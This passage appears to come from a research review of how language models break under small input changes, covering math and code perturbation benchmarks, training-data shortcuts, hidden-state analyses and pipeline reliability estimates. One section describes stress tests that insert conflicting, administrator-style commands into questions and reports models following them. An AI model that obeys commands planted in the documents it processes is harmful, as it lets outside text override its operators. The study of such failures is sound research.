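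Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models, using a statistical model that gives each question its own level of difficulty. Only eight showed a significant change. The new versions of the questions also contained larger numbers than the originals. To allow for this, the researchers added the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each question, so that a question containing 10 and 1,000 gets 1 + 3 = 4. With this measure in the analysis, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

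A model with no significant drop may still have had a small one, since 100 original questions are too few to reveal it. The 22 models that moved in the same direction are not independent evidence, because they all answered the same questions. If the new numbers are harder, the models would tend to drop together.

The remaining accuracy losses probably have several causes. Phi-2's loss disappeared when it wrote a short program to do the calculation, which suggests that it struggled with arithmetic. Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral lost accuracy only with the original prompt format, and larger numbers did not explain the drop, so Długosz and colleagues suspect that these two models relied on patterns from training. The researchers argue that arithmetic errors should not count as failures of reasoning. Both kinds of failure would cost a company money, but it could fix the arithmetic errors by using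 ordinary code for the calculations.

*Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) tested a newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5, on 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems in original and modified form. With step-by-step reasoning, the model's accuracy was only 1.3 percentage points lower on the modified problems, and 1.8% of the problems went from right to wrong. Having the model write and run code did not make it more robust, and the differences between the methods were not statistically significant.

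### Extra clauses, relevant and irrelevant

Researchers add some clauses to make a problem harder. In one template, the task is to find the price of a 60-minute phone call whose rate drops after 10 minutes. A longer version adds a second rate drop after 25 minutes, and the longest also adds a discount on bills over $10. Gemma2-27b-it's accuracy fell by about 25 points between the basic version and the longest one, while o1-preview's did not fall. Such a drop may simply show that the model cannot do longer calculations.

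An irrelevant clause can change a model's answer to a math problem. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The total is 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Showing models eight solved versions of the question without the irrelevant clause helped some models but not others.

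Some clauses are less clearly irrelevant. Another problem asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. Both o1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated items. A person might also wonder why the question mentions a donation if it makes no difference, so part of the loss in accuracy may come from ambiguous questions.

### Failures that cluster on a few values

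In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University examined where models make their few remaining mistakes on school mathematics. They ran three small models on about 100,000 versions of each of nine templates. They asked every question several times and used the most common answer (majority voting).

In one template, some fraction of a juggler's balls are golf balls, and some fraction of the golf balls are blue. Each fraction has 31 possible values, so each value would account for about 3% of failures if they were spread evenly. For gpt-oss-20b on its low reasoning setting, about 82% of failures occurred when the second fraction was 2/7. In one example, the juggler has 168 balls, half are golf balls, and 2/7 of those are blue. The model correctly found 84 golf balls, but then gave 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24.

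The consistent failures must come from particular combinations, such as 2/7 of 84, rather than from the fraction alone. With 24 votes per question, gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.034% of the versions of this template, which implies that it got about 99% of the versions containing 2/7 right.

The other two models had clusters of their own:

- Qwen2.5-Math-7B had 86% of its failures on a drinks template when the ratio of sugar to water ended in 1. It often converted the cup of water into teaspoons. The question adds teaspoons to cups, which is odd, but other values caused far fewer failures.
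- Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had 81% of its failures on a harvest template when the field measured 35 hectares or square yards. It repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong.

Names, drinks and locations made little difference, which fits the GSM-Symbolic results.

Majority voting removes occasional errors but not those that most runs share, so the remaining failures were more clustered. On the juggling template, increasing the votes from 8 to 24 cut gpt-oss-20b's failure rate from 0.142% to 0.034%. Kim and colleagues measured clustering as the share of failures that would have to move to other values to make the spread even. For the blank with the most unevenly spread failures, this share rose from 0.69 to 0.90.

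Such a failure is easy to miss in testing. At a rate of 0.034%, a builder who tries 2,000 random versions has about an even chance of seeing no failure. Yet a user whose work regularly involves 2/7 of 84 would get a wrong answer nearly every time. A supplier that bills the same amount each month could trigger the same error each month, even in a component that had passed thousands of tests. *LPDS* notes that researchers usually choose test versions at random, which makes a small cluster of failures hard to find. Kim and colleagues instead developed a sampling method that concentrates on values where failures are likely.

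Not every set of failures was clustered. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite failed on 2.6% of the versions of a popcorn template, and no value stood out nearly as much. With eight votes, Gemini had no failures on five of the nine templates, and gpt-oss-20b had none on four. The study shows these clusters in small models solving school problems, but larger models and business documents would have to be tested separately.

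### Gaps among similar programming questions

The same kind of gap can appear in programming questions. In *The “Question Neighbourhood” Approach for Systematic Evaluation of Code-Generating LLMs*, Honarvar, Rei and Donaldson present Turbulence, a benchmark of 60 question templates with 100 versions each. They call the versions of one template a neighbourhood. One template asks for a Python function that adds up the even numbers between two positions in a list, and only the positions change between versions. The benchmark's checker runs a set of tests on the model's code, then compares the code's output with that of a correct program on random inputs.

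They tested 22 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at two temperatures, and asked each question five times at each. This let them calculate three scores for every neighbourhood. Suppose two models each answer 100 versions five times:

| Score | Model A: 90 versions always right, 10 always wrong | Model B: 50 versions always right, 50 right in four of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all answers that are right | 0.9 | 0.9 |
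| Share of versions right at least once | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Share of versions right every time | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Both models have the same accuracy, but model A fails on particular values, while model B's answers vary from run to run. Majority voting would therefore help only model B.

Five models had a median accuracy above 0.95 across the neighbourhoods, but each had 9 to 14 neighbourhoods where its accuracy was far below its usual range. Models often solved part of a neighbourhood and failed on the rest. Setting the temperature to 0 made some models more consistent but did little to improve accuracy, as one would expect if many errors depend on the input.

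A new value can also change the difficulty of a programming question. One version asks for the numbers between positions 0 and 1 of a list, excluding both ends, so the correct function always returns an empty list. Honarvar and colleagues included such cases deliberately, because software that writes prompts automatically may produce them. They also had two experienced programmers try a version of every question, which led them to reword 10 templates and correct 10 oracles. Other tests built this way are likely to contain mistakes too.

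### Raising the severity by degrees

Testing a component on one altered version of a task shows whether it fails on that version, but not how far inputs can depart from familiar ones before it fails. One way to find out is to increase the difficulty step by step. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) did this with tasks that people find easy but tedious. On every task, models such as o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed once the difficulty settings were high enough. Results like these help set the limits of an operating envelope, though failure on a much longer task reflects a lack of ability more than brittleness.

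*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) alters the original 100 questions behind GSM-Symbolic in seven ways, with five levels of each. Six kinds of change should leave the answer the same. The seventh makes the question unanswerable, and the model being tested should say so. A language model generated 5,673 candidates, and automatic checks, some of them using language models, accepted 4,473. For most kinds of change, the level depends on how much of the text actually changed, so a change intended for level 3 counts as level 2 if it turned out milder.

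The collapse point is the first level $k$ at which accuracy falls below 80% of the model's accuracy on the unaltered questions, $L_0$:

$$\text{collapse point} = \min\{k : \mathrm{acc}(L_k) < 0.8 \times \mathrm{acc}(L_0)\}$$

For example, o4-mini got 98% of the unaltered questions right, so it collapses when its accuracy falls below 78.4%. The threshold for the weaker phi4-mini is about 58%.

| Change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | phi4-mini |
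|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | none | none | none | none |
| Typos and other noise | none | none | none | level 2 |
| Formatting | none | none | none | none |
| Irrelevant sentences | none | none | level 1 | none |
| Extra background | none | none | level 3 | none |
| Conflicting instructions | level 5 | level 5 | level 2 | level 4 |
| Unanswerable question | type 3 | type 3 | type 3 | type 5 |

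The two strongest models coped with all five changes to wording, layout and background. Noise barely harmed o4-mini's performance, whereas the typos in Zhu and colleagues' experiments clearly harmed GPT-5.4's. This difference may be because Golsefid's checks rejected any question whose numbers had changed. Irrelevant sentences also did little harm to the performance of o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, although these sentences may have been less misleading than the clauses in GSM-Symbolic.

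Conflicting instructions affected all four models. The mildest instructions were suggestions with words such as "perhaps", and the strongest imitated commands from an administrator. GPT-4o-mini's performance collapsed at level 2, where the added text only hinted at the wrong operation. Results for the stronger commands are harder to interpret, because a model that obeys an instruction in its prompt may still have understood the problem. It is clearer that an invoice reader should not obey such commands, because a supplier's document has no authority to change how it works.

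The five types of unanswerable question are different categories, so a collapse at type 3 is not evidence about severity. The models scored 92–95% when essential information was missing and 78–90% when the question cited made-up evidence. They did worse on values no one can know yet (36–74%) and on made-up entities (33–67%). On impossible premises, the three larger models scored only 7–8%, because they usually did the arithmetic and returned a number. The smallest, phi4-mini, scored 47%. GPT-4o-mini judged all the answers, including its own, and no person checked a sample of its verdicts, so the exact scores are uncertain.

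A delivery date of 31 February would be an impossible premise for the invoice reader, which should send the page to a clerk. A model that behaves like the three larger ones might return a plausible date instead. A test set of only valid invoices, however large, would not reveal this failure.

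## Evidence on causes from training data and model internals

Researchers study why small changes break a component by examining the text models are trained on and the numbers they compute as they answer. The strongest evidence comes from experiments that alter either of these and measure the effect. Studies that only observe a model can show that two things occur together, but not that one causes the other.

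### Why a good test score does not settle which rule a model learned

Training adjusts a model until its outputs fit a large set of examples, but many rules may fit those examples equally well. Suppose that on every invoice in a company's training and test sets, the total due is the last amount on the page, the largest amount, and the amount beside the words "Total due". A model that relies on any one of these cues gets a perfect score. These cues point to different amounts only on an unusual invoice, such as one with a payment summary at the bottom. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this problem underspecification, because the data does not specify which rule the model should learn.

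A larger test set may not help. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of the tested distribution on which two rules give different answers. The chance that $n$ randomly drawn tests contain no such input is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If the rules differ on one invoice in 1,000, a test set of 300 invoices has a 74% chance of containing none of those cases. If the rules never differ within the tested distribution, $\varepsilon$ is 0 and no number of tests drawn from it will reveal a difference. The rules may still differ on many documents from a new supplier.

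*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, a 2020 survey by Geirhos and colleagues, covers a closely related idea. A shortcut is an easy cue that usually accompanies the right answer in the training data. For example, an image classifier might recognise cows by the grass around them and then miss a cow on a beach. Underspecification implies that a model with good scores could have learned a shortcut, but only experiments can show whether a particular model has.

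### Probable and improbable text

Language models first learn by predicting the next piece of text, so they get much more practice with common sequences than with rare ones. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues argued that this training explains some of the models' limitations. (Autoregression means writing text piece by piece.) They predicted that a model will do worse when the task, the input or the correct output is improbable.

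McCoy, Yao and colleagues later repeated their tests on o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering (*When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, 2024). The model did better than earlier ones but was still more accurate on probable examples and tasks, and it produced less hidden reasoning on them. The researchers conclude that training for reasoning reduces this sensitivity to probability but may not remove it. The size of the effect may be quite different in current models, since o1 dates from 2024.

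If the account is right, an invoice reader should make more mistakes with unusual amounts than with common ones. A builder could check this by comparing common and unusual totals that are equally hard to read, such as those with the same number of digits in the same layout.

### Sentence patterns tied to subjects

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) built a shortcut into training data. The shortcut was a sentence's grammatical pattern, meaning its sequence of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. A model that has seen the pattern of "Where is Paris located?" mostly in geography questions might treat the pattern as a sign that the answer is a country. In one example, a model answered "France" even to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same pattern but no meaning.

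They count a pattern $\tau$ as spuriously linked to a subject area $d$ when it is much more common there than in the data as a whole:

$$P(\tau \mid d) \gg P(\tau)$$

The team built the training data from facts derived from Wikipedia, each linking two things, such as Paris and France. The facts belonged to 17 types, including country, occupation and genre, and each type had its own sentence pattern. A sentence about a country might state that Paris "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" France. The team kept the wording vague so that no single word would reveal the subject. It then trained three sizes of OLMo-2, an open model, on 21,606 examples and asked the models to supply the second half of each pair.

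There were five versions of the test sentences:

- Exact sentences use the wording from training.
- Synonym sentences replace key words with words of similar meaning.
- Antonym sentences use words of opposite meaning, which breaks the sense but keeps the pattern.
- Disfluent sentences contain random words that fit the pattern.
- Paraphrases keep the meaning and change the pattern.

The team tested each version on facts placed in sentences made for that type of fact and in sentences made for another type, such as a country fact in a sentence made for genres. The table shows the share of correct answers.

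| Version | 1B, own type | 1B, other type | 7B, own type | 7B, other type | 13B, own type | 13B, other type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonym | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.43 | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonym | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Disfluent | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

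With the familiar pattern, all three models got at least 90% right, even when antonyms broke the meaning. With another type's pattern, accuracy on the exact sentences fell to between 40% and 51%, although the facts were the same. Unfamiliar wording cannot explain the whole drop, because the largest model still scored 84% on paraphrases with a new structure but only 40% on a pattern it had learned for other facts. Random words lowered accuracy everywhere, so the models did not rely on the pattern alone.

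Because the researchers created the link themselves, this is good evidence that training data can make a model depend on sentence patterns. But the wording was so vague that the pattern became the main clue to which fact a sentence was about. A sentence stating only that a film has a relationship with something could be about its director, composer or genre. Relying on the pattern was therefore partly a sensible response to the data, and ordinary training data usually contains better clues.

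Shaib and colleagues also tested existing models on tasks from FlanV2, a public collection of training tasks. OLMo-2-7B had to judge whether short messages were positive or negative, and its accuracy on the synonym version fell from 0.85 to 0.48 when the instructions followed a pattern from another subject area. On e-SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, its accuracy fell from 0.61 to 0.46. The larger Llama 4 Maverick hardly changed on e-SNLI, going from 0.84 to 0.81. These results are correlational, since no one altered the models' training data. The borrowed patterns may also have been less clear as instructions.

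### Batches of training data that teach unintended triggers

Post-training turns a model that has learned to predict text into an assistant. Developers combine many datasets, each meant to teach one behaviour, such as writing code or correcting a user's mistakes. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, argue that these datasets, or chunks, also teach accidental patterns. A dataset contains examples of a behaviour but rarely specifies exactly when the behaviour is appropriate, so the model may link it to an incidental feature of the examples, such as their phrasing or layout.

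When the researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5 "Is 5+8=13?", it replied that the sum was wrong and then gave 13 as the right result, so the fault was evidently not in its arithmetic. They then tried about 60 wordings of a similar question, 20 times each. Haiku answered "no" every time to "Is 2+5=7?" and "Is it correct that 2+5=7?", but never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?" or "Is (2+5)=7?". Writing the first number as 2.0 left the rate of "no" answers at 100%, while writing the second as 5.0 cut it to 5%. The researchers found no clear rule behind these differences.

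They did not trace this failure to its source. Instead, they looked for the causes of failures in Tülu 3, an open assistant whose developer, the research institute Ai2, has released all the training data. They used an automated search tool, SURF, to find failures and a second tool, TURF, to look for their origins in the data.

To prepare, TURF has a language model write ten short descriptions of every training prompt and ten of every response. A prompt's descriptions might include "uses formal vocabulary". Another model converts the descriptions into lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings, and TURF sorts the prompt descriptions into 25,000 groups. It then traces a failure in four steps:

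1. A language model describes the faulty response in ten phrases without seeing the definition of the failure. Another model call, which includes the definition, picks the three phrases most responsible.
2. For each chosen phrase, TURF finds the 1,000 most similar response descriptions in the training data.
3. It counts which groups of prompt descriptions occur most often alongside those responses.
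4. It matches the failing prompt's own descriptions to these groups. The match with the highest count is the suspected trigger.

Tülu 3 sometimes wrote unrequested code when a prompt used elaborate language. TURF found formal vocabulary in the prompts of 831 of the 1,000 matches. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses come from a single coding dataset. Even a small part of the training data can have an effect. Only 220 of about 940,000 prompts taught Tülu 3 that Ai2 made it, yet it sometimes credited Ai2 with other companies' models.

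These counts are correlations, and a feature that is common throughout the data could score highly without causing anything, so Murray and colleagues also ran experiments. One mathematics dataset contains much more LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, than the others, and 65% of its answers use a Python algebra package. When the team added LaTeX to other mathematics questions without changing their meaning, Tülu 3 used the package 50% more often. It could not run the code, so it made up the results, and its accuracy fell.

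In another experiment, closer to document processing, the team rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of Tülu 3's data-extraction examples, with labels such as "Context:". The model's answers became 70% shorter on average, often a single word with no working, and accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B, which was trained on different data, barely changed. Changing the prompt showed that the style caused the shorter answers. The comparison with Qwen2 is weaker evidence that Tülu 3's training data was responsible.

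The most direct evidence comes from ablations, in which researchers remove part of a system and measure the effect. Tülu 3 learned to reject false claims about inventions from about 250 training prompts, such as one asking when James Watt invented the airplane. It also learned to reject true claims, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Researchers trained new models, varying the number of these prompts and the number of questions about true inventions. Removing false-claim prompts or adding questions about true inventions reduced the wrongful denials, and every version still rejected over 90% of false claims. In this case, the mix of training data caused the failure, and a better balance largely avoided the trade-off between accepting true claims and rejecting false ones.

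The retraining covered only supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example answers. Later reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, strengthened some of Tülu 3's accidental habits and weakened others but generally did not remove them. The habits also persisted in the largest version, which has 405 billion parameters.

Context strongly affected how often the models failed. Placing other exchanges before the question reduced the wrongful denials, even when those exchanges were examples of denial. The standing instructions that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models also greatly reduced the failures SURF found in those models. A builder should test a component with the full prompt it will use, since a failure on a bare question may not occur in the pipeline.

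### How a small change spreads through a model

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. The model uses the last token's hidden state in the final layer to calculate the probability of each possible next token.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, used calculus to relate changes in hidden states to changes in the answer. Let $\mathbf{h}_0$ and $\mathbf{h}_1$ be the hidden states for two prompts with the same meaning, and let $\Delta\mathbf{h}$ be the difference between them. Let $\pi(y \mid \mathbf{h})$ be the probability of the correct answer $y$. A first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a curve by a straight line, gives

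$$\Delta \log \pi(y \mid \mathbf{h}) \approx \mathbf{g}\cdot\Delta\mathbf{h}$$

Here $\mathbf{g}$ is the gradient, a list showing how fast the log probability changes as each number in the hidden state changes. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this product can be no larger than the two lengths multiplied together:

$$|\mathbf{g}\cdot\Delta\mathbf{h}| \le \|\mathbf{g}\|\,\|\Delta\mathbf{h}\|$$

For example, a hidden state might have only two numbers and a gradient of (0.3, 0.4), whose length is 0.5. If the prompts' hidden states differ by (3, 4), a distance of 5, the log probability changes by 0.9 + 1.6 = 2.5, the most that the bound allows. If they differ by (4, −3), the distance is again 5, but the change is 1.2 − 1.2 = 0. The bound therefore limits the change in log probability but doesn't predict its size.

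Liu and Chu calculated the bound in 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters, using 12 prompt layouts. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones, and the bound rose even though the gradient shrank. By contrast, an image classifier they trained for comparison mostly brought pictures of the same kind of object closer together until its final stage. Liu and Chu conclude that language models are sensitive to wording because they do not group equivalent prompts in this way.

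The image classifier's distances are not fully comparable with the language models'. Liu and Chu scaled the classifier's vectors to a length of 1, which makes a distance above 2 impossible, but clearly did not scale the language models' vectors. If hidden states get longer in later layers, the distance between them can grow even when they point in similar directions. The straight-line approximation is also least reliable over large distances.

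In most of Liu and Chu's tests, typos moved the hidden states further than stray punctuation and capitals did, and paraphrases moved them least. They attribute the effect of typos to words being broken into different tokens. The order fits the Brittlebench results, in which damaged words generally did more harm than paraphrases. Within each family of models, those with a higher average bound were also more sensitive to prompt changes. Both findings are correlations, and the second rests on two or three models per family.

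Liu and Chu also ran a causal test. They ran one prompt partway through the model, replaced its hidden state with that of an equivalent prompt, and let the model finish. In Qwen1.5-4B, the average difference in log probability between the two prompts was 2.49 without the replacement, which corresponds to the answer being about 12 times as likely under one prompt as under the other. Replacing the hidden state three quarters of the way through the model cut the difference to 0.73, or a factor of about 2. This confirms that the effect of wording passes through the hidden states. But the replacement copies everything in the hidden state, so the test does not show that distance in particular makes a model sensitive.

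### Direction matters as well as distance

In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the role of direction in two larger models, Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 31B. They rewrote 500 MMLU questions in six ways. Of the rewrites of questions that the models had originally answered correctly, Qwen got 8.1% wrong and Gemma got 7.2% wrong.

The team first tried to predict these failures from three measurements: the correct option's lead over its closest rival on the original question, the distance between the hidden states of the original and the rewrite at a later layer, and how much that distance grew over the next few layers. On questions and types of rewrite not used to fit the predictor, it reached an AUROC of 0.953 for Qwen and 0.910 for Gemma. Using the lead alone gave 0.869 and 0.787. A model is thus more likely to fail on a reworded question if its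 original answer only narrowly beat the alternatives.

These predictions are correlational, and their accuracy is probably somewhat overstated because the team chose which layers to measure using the same questions. On ReClor, a test of logical reading, the lead alone predicted Qwen's failures better than the three measurements together (AUROC 0.956 against 0.926), though there were only 15 failures. An AI-assisted check also rejected three of the six types of rewrite because they might have changed the task, but leaving them out hardly affected the accuracy of the prediction.

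To test what causes the failures, Hu and colleagues edited the last token's hidden state at layer 54 of Qwen's 64 layers. Moving it halfway back towards its value for the original question corrected 51% of 72 failures, while random changes of the same size corrected about 3%.

A stricter experiment changed only the direction of part of the difference, keeping the distance and its growth the same. When the new direction came from a successful rewrite of the same question, 33 of 44 failures (75%) became correct, compared with about 39% when the direction was random. Directions from failed rewrites made 34% of correct answers wrong, compared with about 1% for random directions. Direction therefore has a causal effect on correctness that distance alone does not capture.

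The researchers' first attempt to locate the problem in a single part of the model gave no clear average benefit across all rewrites. A revised method, applied only to failed rewrites of new questions, corrected 13 of 27, while random changes corrected none in 108 attempts. Each correction relied on hidden states from another version of the same question, which a deployed component does not have. The researchers also found no single harmful direction that a developer could remove.

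The failures also depended on the order of the answer options. Of the 32 rewrites that caused a failure, 28 did so in only one of the four orders tested, and none did so in all four. A tester who tries each rewrite in a single order could miss most such failures, or wrongly attribute a failure to the rewrite alone.

### Circuits and single added words

Some researchers look for circuits, groups of internal features that work together to produce an answer. Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt PerturbAItions*, added one polite, random or insulting word to the end of 900 questions. Random words such as "banana" lowered the accuracy of all seven models tested, although the drop was not statistically significant for one of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 59.1% to 45.9%, and GPT-5-nano from 64.7% to 60.3%. The models had to answer with a single token in these tests, and when they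 could answer freely, the effects were smaller and mostly not significant.

The team then traced circuits in three small models with up to 2 billion parameters. They replaced parts of each model with an approximation whose features are easier to interpret, and estimated how much each feature contributed to the answer. They classed the features whose activity varied least between versions of a question as core, and those that varied most as variant. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, a random word raised the average activity of variant features by 155% and their influence on the answer by 55%. Core features became less active and less influential, but those decreases were not significant.

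The large change in the variant features' activity is partly a result of the method, because the researchers selected those features for having changed. Many of the most active features simply represented the added word. On MMLU, random words made variant features less influential. The team did not switch any features off to see whether accuracy recovered, so these results are correlations and do not establish that the extra word diverted the model from its reasoning. The researchers warn against treating them as definitive causal explanations.

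### Training models to be less sensitive

If narrow training data causes brittleness, training on more varied prompts should reduce it. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* tested this by training four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 48 datasets, using several human-written phrasings of each task. It then evaluated them on 11 datasets of other kinds.

Mixing the phrasings at random raised the average Rouge-L score by between 1.4 and 4.1 points, compared with using one phrasing per task. Rouge-L measures how much of the expected answer's wording appears in the model's answer. Using five phrasings of every example required five times as many training steps. The method did not reliably make a model's answers to the same question more consistent. On average, 54% of the variation came from particular combinations of phrasing and question, so replacing the worst phrasing would leave much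 of the variation.

The thesis attributes part of the difficulty to how training works. Each training example produces a gradient, which shows how to adjust each parameter to improve the model's answer. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the gradients from at least two phrasings of the same example pointed in opposite directions for 57% of the parameters. Averaging the gradients cancelled about a fifth of their size.

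Prompt-TIES, one proposed remedy, discards the smallest adjustments, then averages only those in the prevailing direction for each parameter. If three phrasings produce adjustments of +3, +2 and −4, the ordinary average is about 0.33, while Prompt-TIES averages only +3 and +2 to get 2.5. This method and a similar one roughly halved the variation between phrasings in the two smallest models, though accuracy fell in one model and rose in the other. The two 8-billion-parameter models did not show the same advantage, possibly because the training adjusted only a small set of added parameters.

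The thesis also tested whether grouping equivalent prompts inside the model, which Liu and Chu found lacking, would help. Models that grouped prompts by meaning tended to be more accurate, but the grouping did not cause the better performance. Training that directly rewarded grouping in the two smallest models made it much stronger, yet their scores fell by 0.4 and 4.4 points and their answers became no more consistent. Across all the methods, the gap between a model's scores on its best and worst phrasings remained between 34% and 57% of its average score.

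Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, had more success with a similar idea, but on a narrower problem. They damaged the instructions for three text-classification tasks, choosing the typos or word replacements that did the most harm, and tested repairs on Llama 3 8B and the older Flan-T5. They measured the loss as

$$\text{drop rate} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the damaged instruction}}{\text{accuracy with the original instruction}}$$

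A fall from 90% to 72%, for example, gives a drop rate of 0.20. The repairs worked as follows:

- Alignment trains the model to give damaged and clean instructions similar hidden states.
- Self-denoising asks the model to correct the instruction before using it, once or up to five times.
- Ensembling generates several versions of the instruction and takes a majority vote on the answers.
- Perplexity smoothing replaces important words with ones that make the instruction more probable.

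| Repair | Drop rate, word replacements | Drop rate, typos | Average reduction in the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.174 | 0.077 | |
| Perplexity smoothing | 0.182 | 0.110 | −16.3% |
| Ensembling | 0.130 | 0.037 | 33.3% |
| Alignment | 0.113 | 0.053 | 33.8% |
| Self-denoising, once | 0.130 | 0.016 | 41.7% |
| Self-denoising, repeated | 0.125 | 0.015 | 44.3% |
| Repeated self-denoising after extra training | 0.072 | 0.030 | 59.2% |

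Extra training on 2,900 pairs of damaged and clean texts gave the best average result. It helped with replaced words but made typo correction slightly worse. Some of the training pairs came from PromptBench, which also supplied the test instructions, so the gains might be smaller on unfamiliar material. None of the repairs noticeably affected accuracy when the instruction was clean.

Self-denoising needs extra calls to the model, but a builder whose instructions never change would make them only once. Cleaning up each incoming document would take more calls and carry a risk that these experiments did not test. A model that corrects the spelling on an invoice might also change an unusual but accurate amount.

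## Experiments on whole pipelines and agents

Most of the experiments described so far changed the input of a single model. In a pipeline, a model's input is often the output of an earlier step, so a small error in one step can give the next an unfamiliar input. Testing components separately can miss this, because the builders' test inputs may not resemble what the earlier steps produce. The problem also affects agents, systems in which a model works towards a goal over several steps, choosing its own actions and using tools such as databases or search engines.

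### How an error reaches the next step

Suppose the company replaces the model in its invoice reader, and the new model labels the amount "invoiceTotal" instead of "total". The payment code finds no "total" and stops, which is a nuisance, but someone will notice it. A change of date format can do more harm. If the new model puts the day first and the code expects the month first, 03/04/2026 is still a valid date, so the code reports no error and schedules the payment for the wrong day.

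Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, describe output that is wrong but well formed. A later step may hide the error, pass it on or turn it into a different one, so the step where a failure becomes visible may not be the one that caused it. Pan and colleagues give an example in which no component seems to have failed. A maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, its language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician follows it.

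In *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations*, Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues tested small language models in a driving simulator. Removing sensor readings or adding noise to them changed the models' driving actions.

### Why multiplying success rates misleads

A simple estimate of a pipeline's reliability multiplies the success rates $r_i$ of its $n$ steps:

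$$R = \prod_{i=1}^{n} r_i$$

If ten steps each succeed on 98% of inputs and fail independently, the whole pipeline succeeds on 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, of inputs. Nearly one invoice in five would go wrong, although every step did well in its own tests. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for running agents, warns that failures are often not independent because steps share models, data or infrastructure.

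The table shows how much the assumption matters in two systems where every step or reader fails on 2% of invoices. One column covers a chain of ten steps that must all succeed. The other covers two invoice readers, one checking the other, where an error gets through only if both are wrong.

| How failures coincide | All ten steps succeed | Both readers are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Never on the same invoice | 80% | 0% |
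| Independently | 81.7% | 0.04% |
| Always on the same invoices | 98% | 2% |

Shared failures therefore help a chain but make a second reader useless. A builder cannot tell from the separate success rates which row applies.

In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) measured how often agents fail together. In each of 18,000 tasks, one agent handed its work to another, and the researchers used fixed rules to judge whether each had done its part correctly. When both agents used the same model, Mistral Small 24B, both failed on 90% of the tasks on which at least one failed. If the two invoice readers' errors overlapped this much, both would be wrong on about 1.9% of invoices, 47 times the rate expected if their errors were independent.

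Giving the second agent a different model weakened the link significantly. Choosing that model from a different vendor did not weaken it significantly further. The researchers assigned the models themselves, so this is good evidence that sharing a model causes agents to fail together. But the shared model may not explain the whole 90%, since some tasks are harder for any model and the second agent worked from the first one's output.

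Bhardwaj and colleagues also propose a safer way to estimate a pipeline's reliability. The builder runs the whole pipeline, records which steps fail on the same tasks, and calculates the lowest success rate compatible with those records. In a four-step pipeline, using 14 of these measurements instead of 10 raised the guaranteed minimum from 24.6% to 41.2%. Without records of joint failures, the minimum is often too low to be useful. For a ten-step pipeline, it falls to zero once the steps' average success rate drops below 90%.

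The simple product can also be too pessimistic because it leaves out validators, the checks between steps. If a check after each of the ten steps catches nine in ten errors and a clerk corrects them, each step passes on an error in 0.2% of cases instead of 2%, and the pipeline's success rate rises from 82% to 98%. This again assumes that a check doesn't fail on the same inputs as the step it checks, which is doubtful if the same model performs both.

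### Three models and a vote

Tunctürk and colleagues tested voting among three different models in a pipeline that looks up chemical hazards. One agent finds a substance's page on the European Chemicals Agency's website, another captures the page as images, and a third reads the codes for the official hazard statements. The researchers ran the third step with each model and kept every code that a majority reported. Voting cannot correct an error from an earlier step, because all three models would receive the same wrong page.

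They tested nine substances ten times each. On the seven with more than one hazard statement, GPT-5-mini made no mistakes, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in 7 of 69 runs, and the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-3B failed in 30 of 70. The vote failed in 1 of 70. The vote would have protected a company that had chosen one of the weaker models, but GPT-5-mini alone did at least as well.

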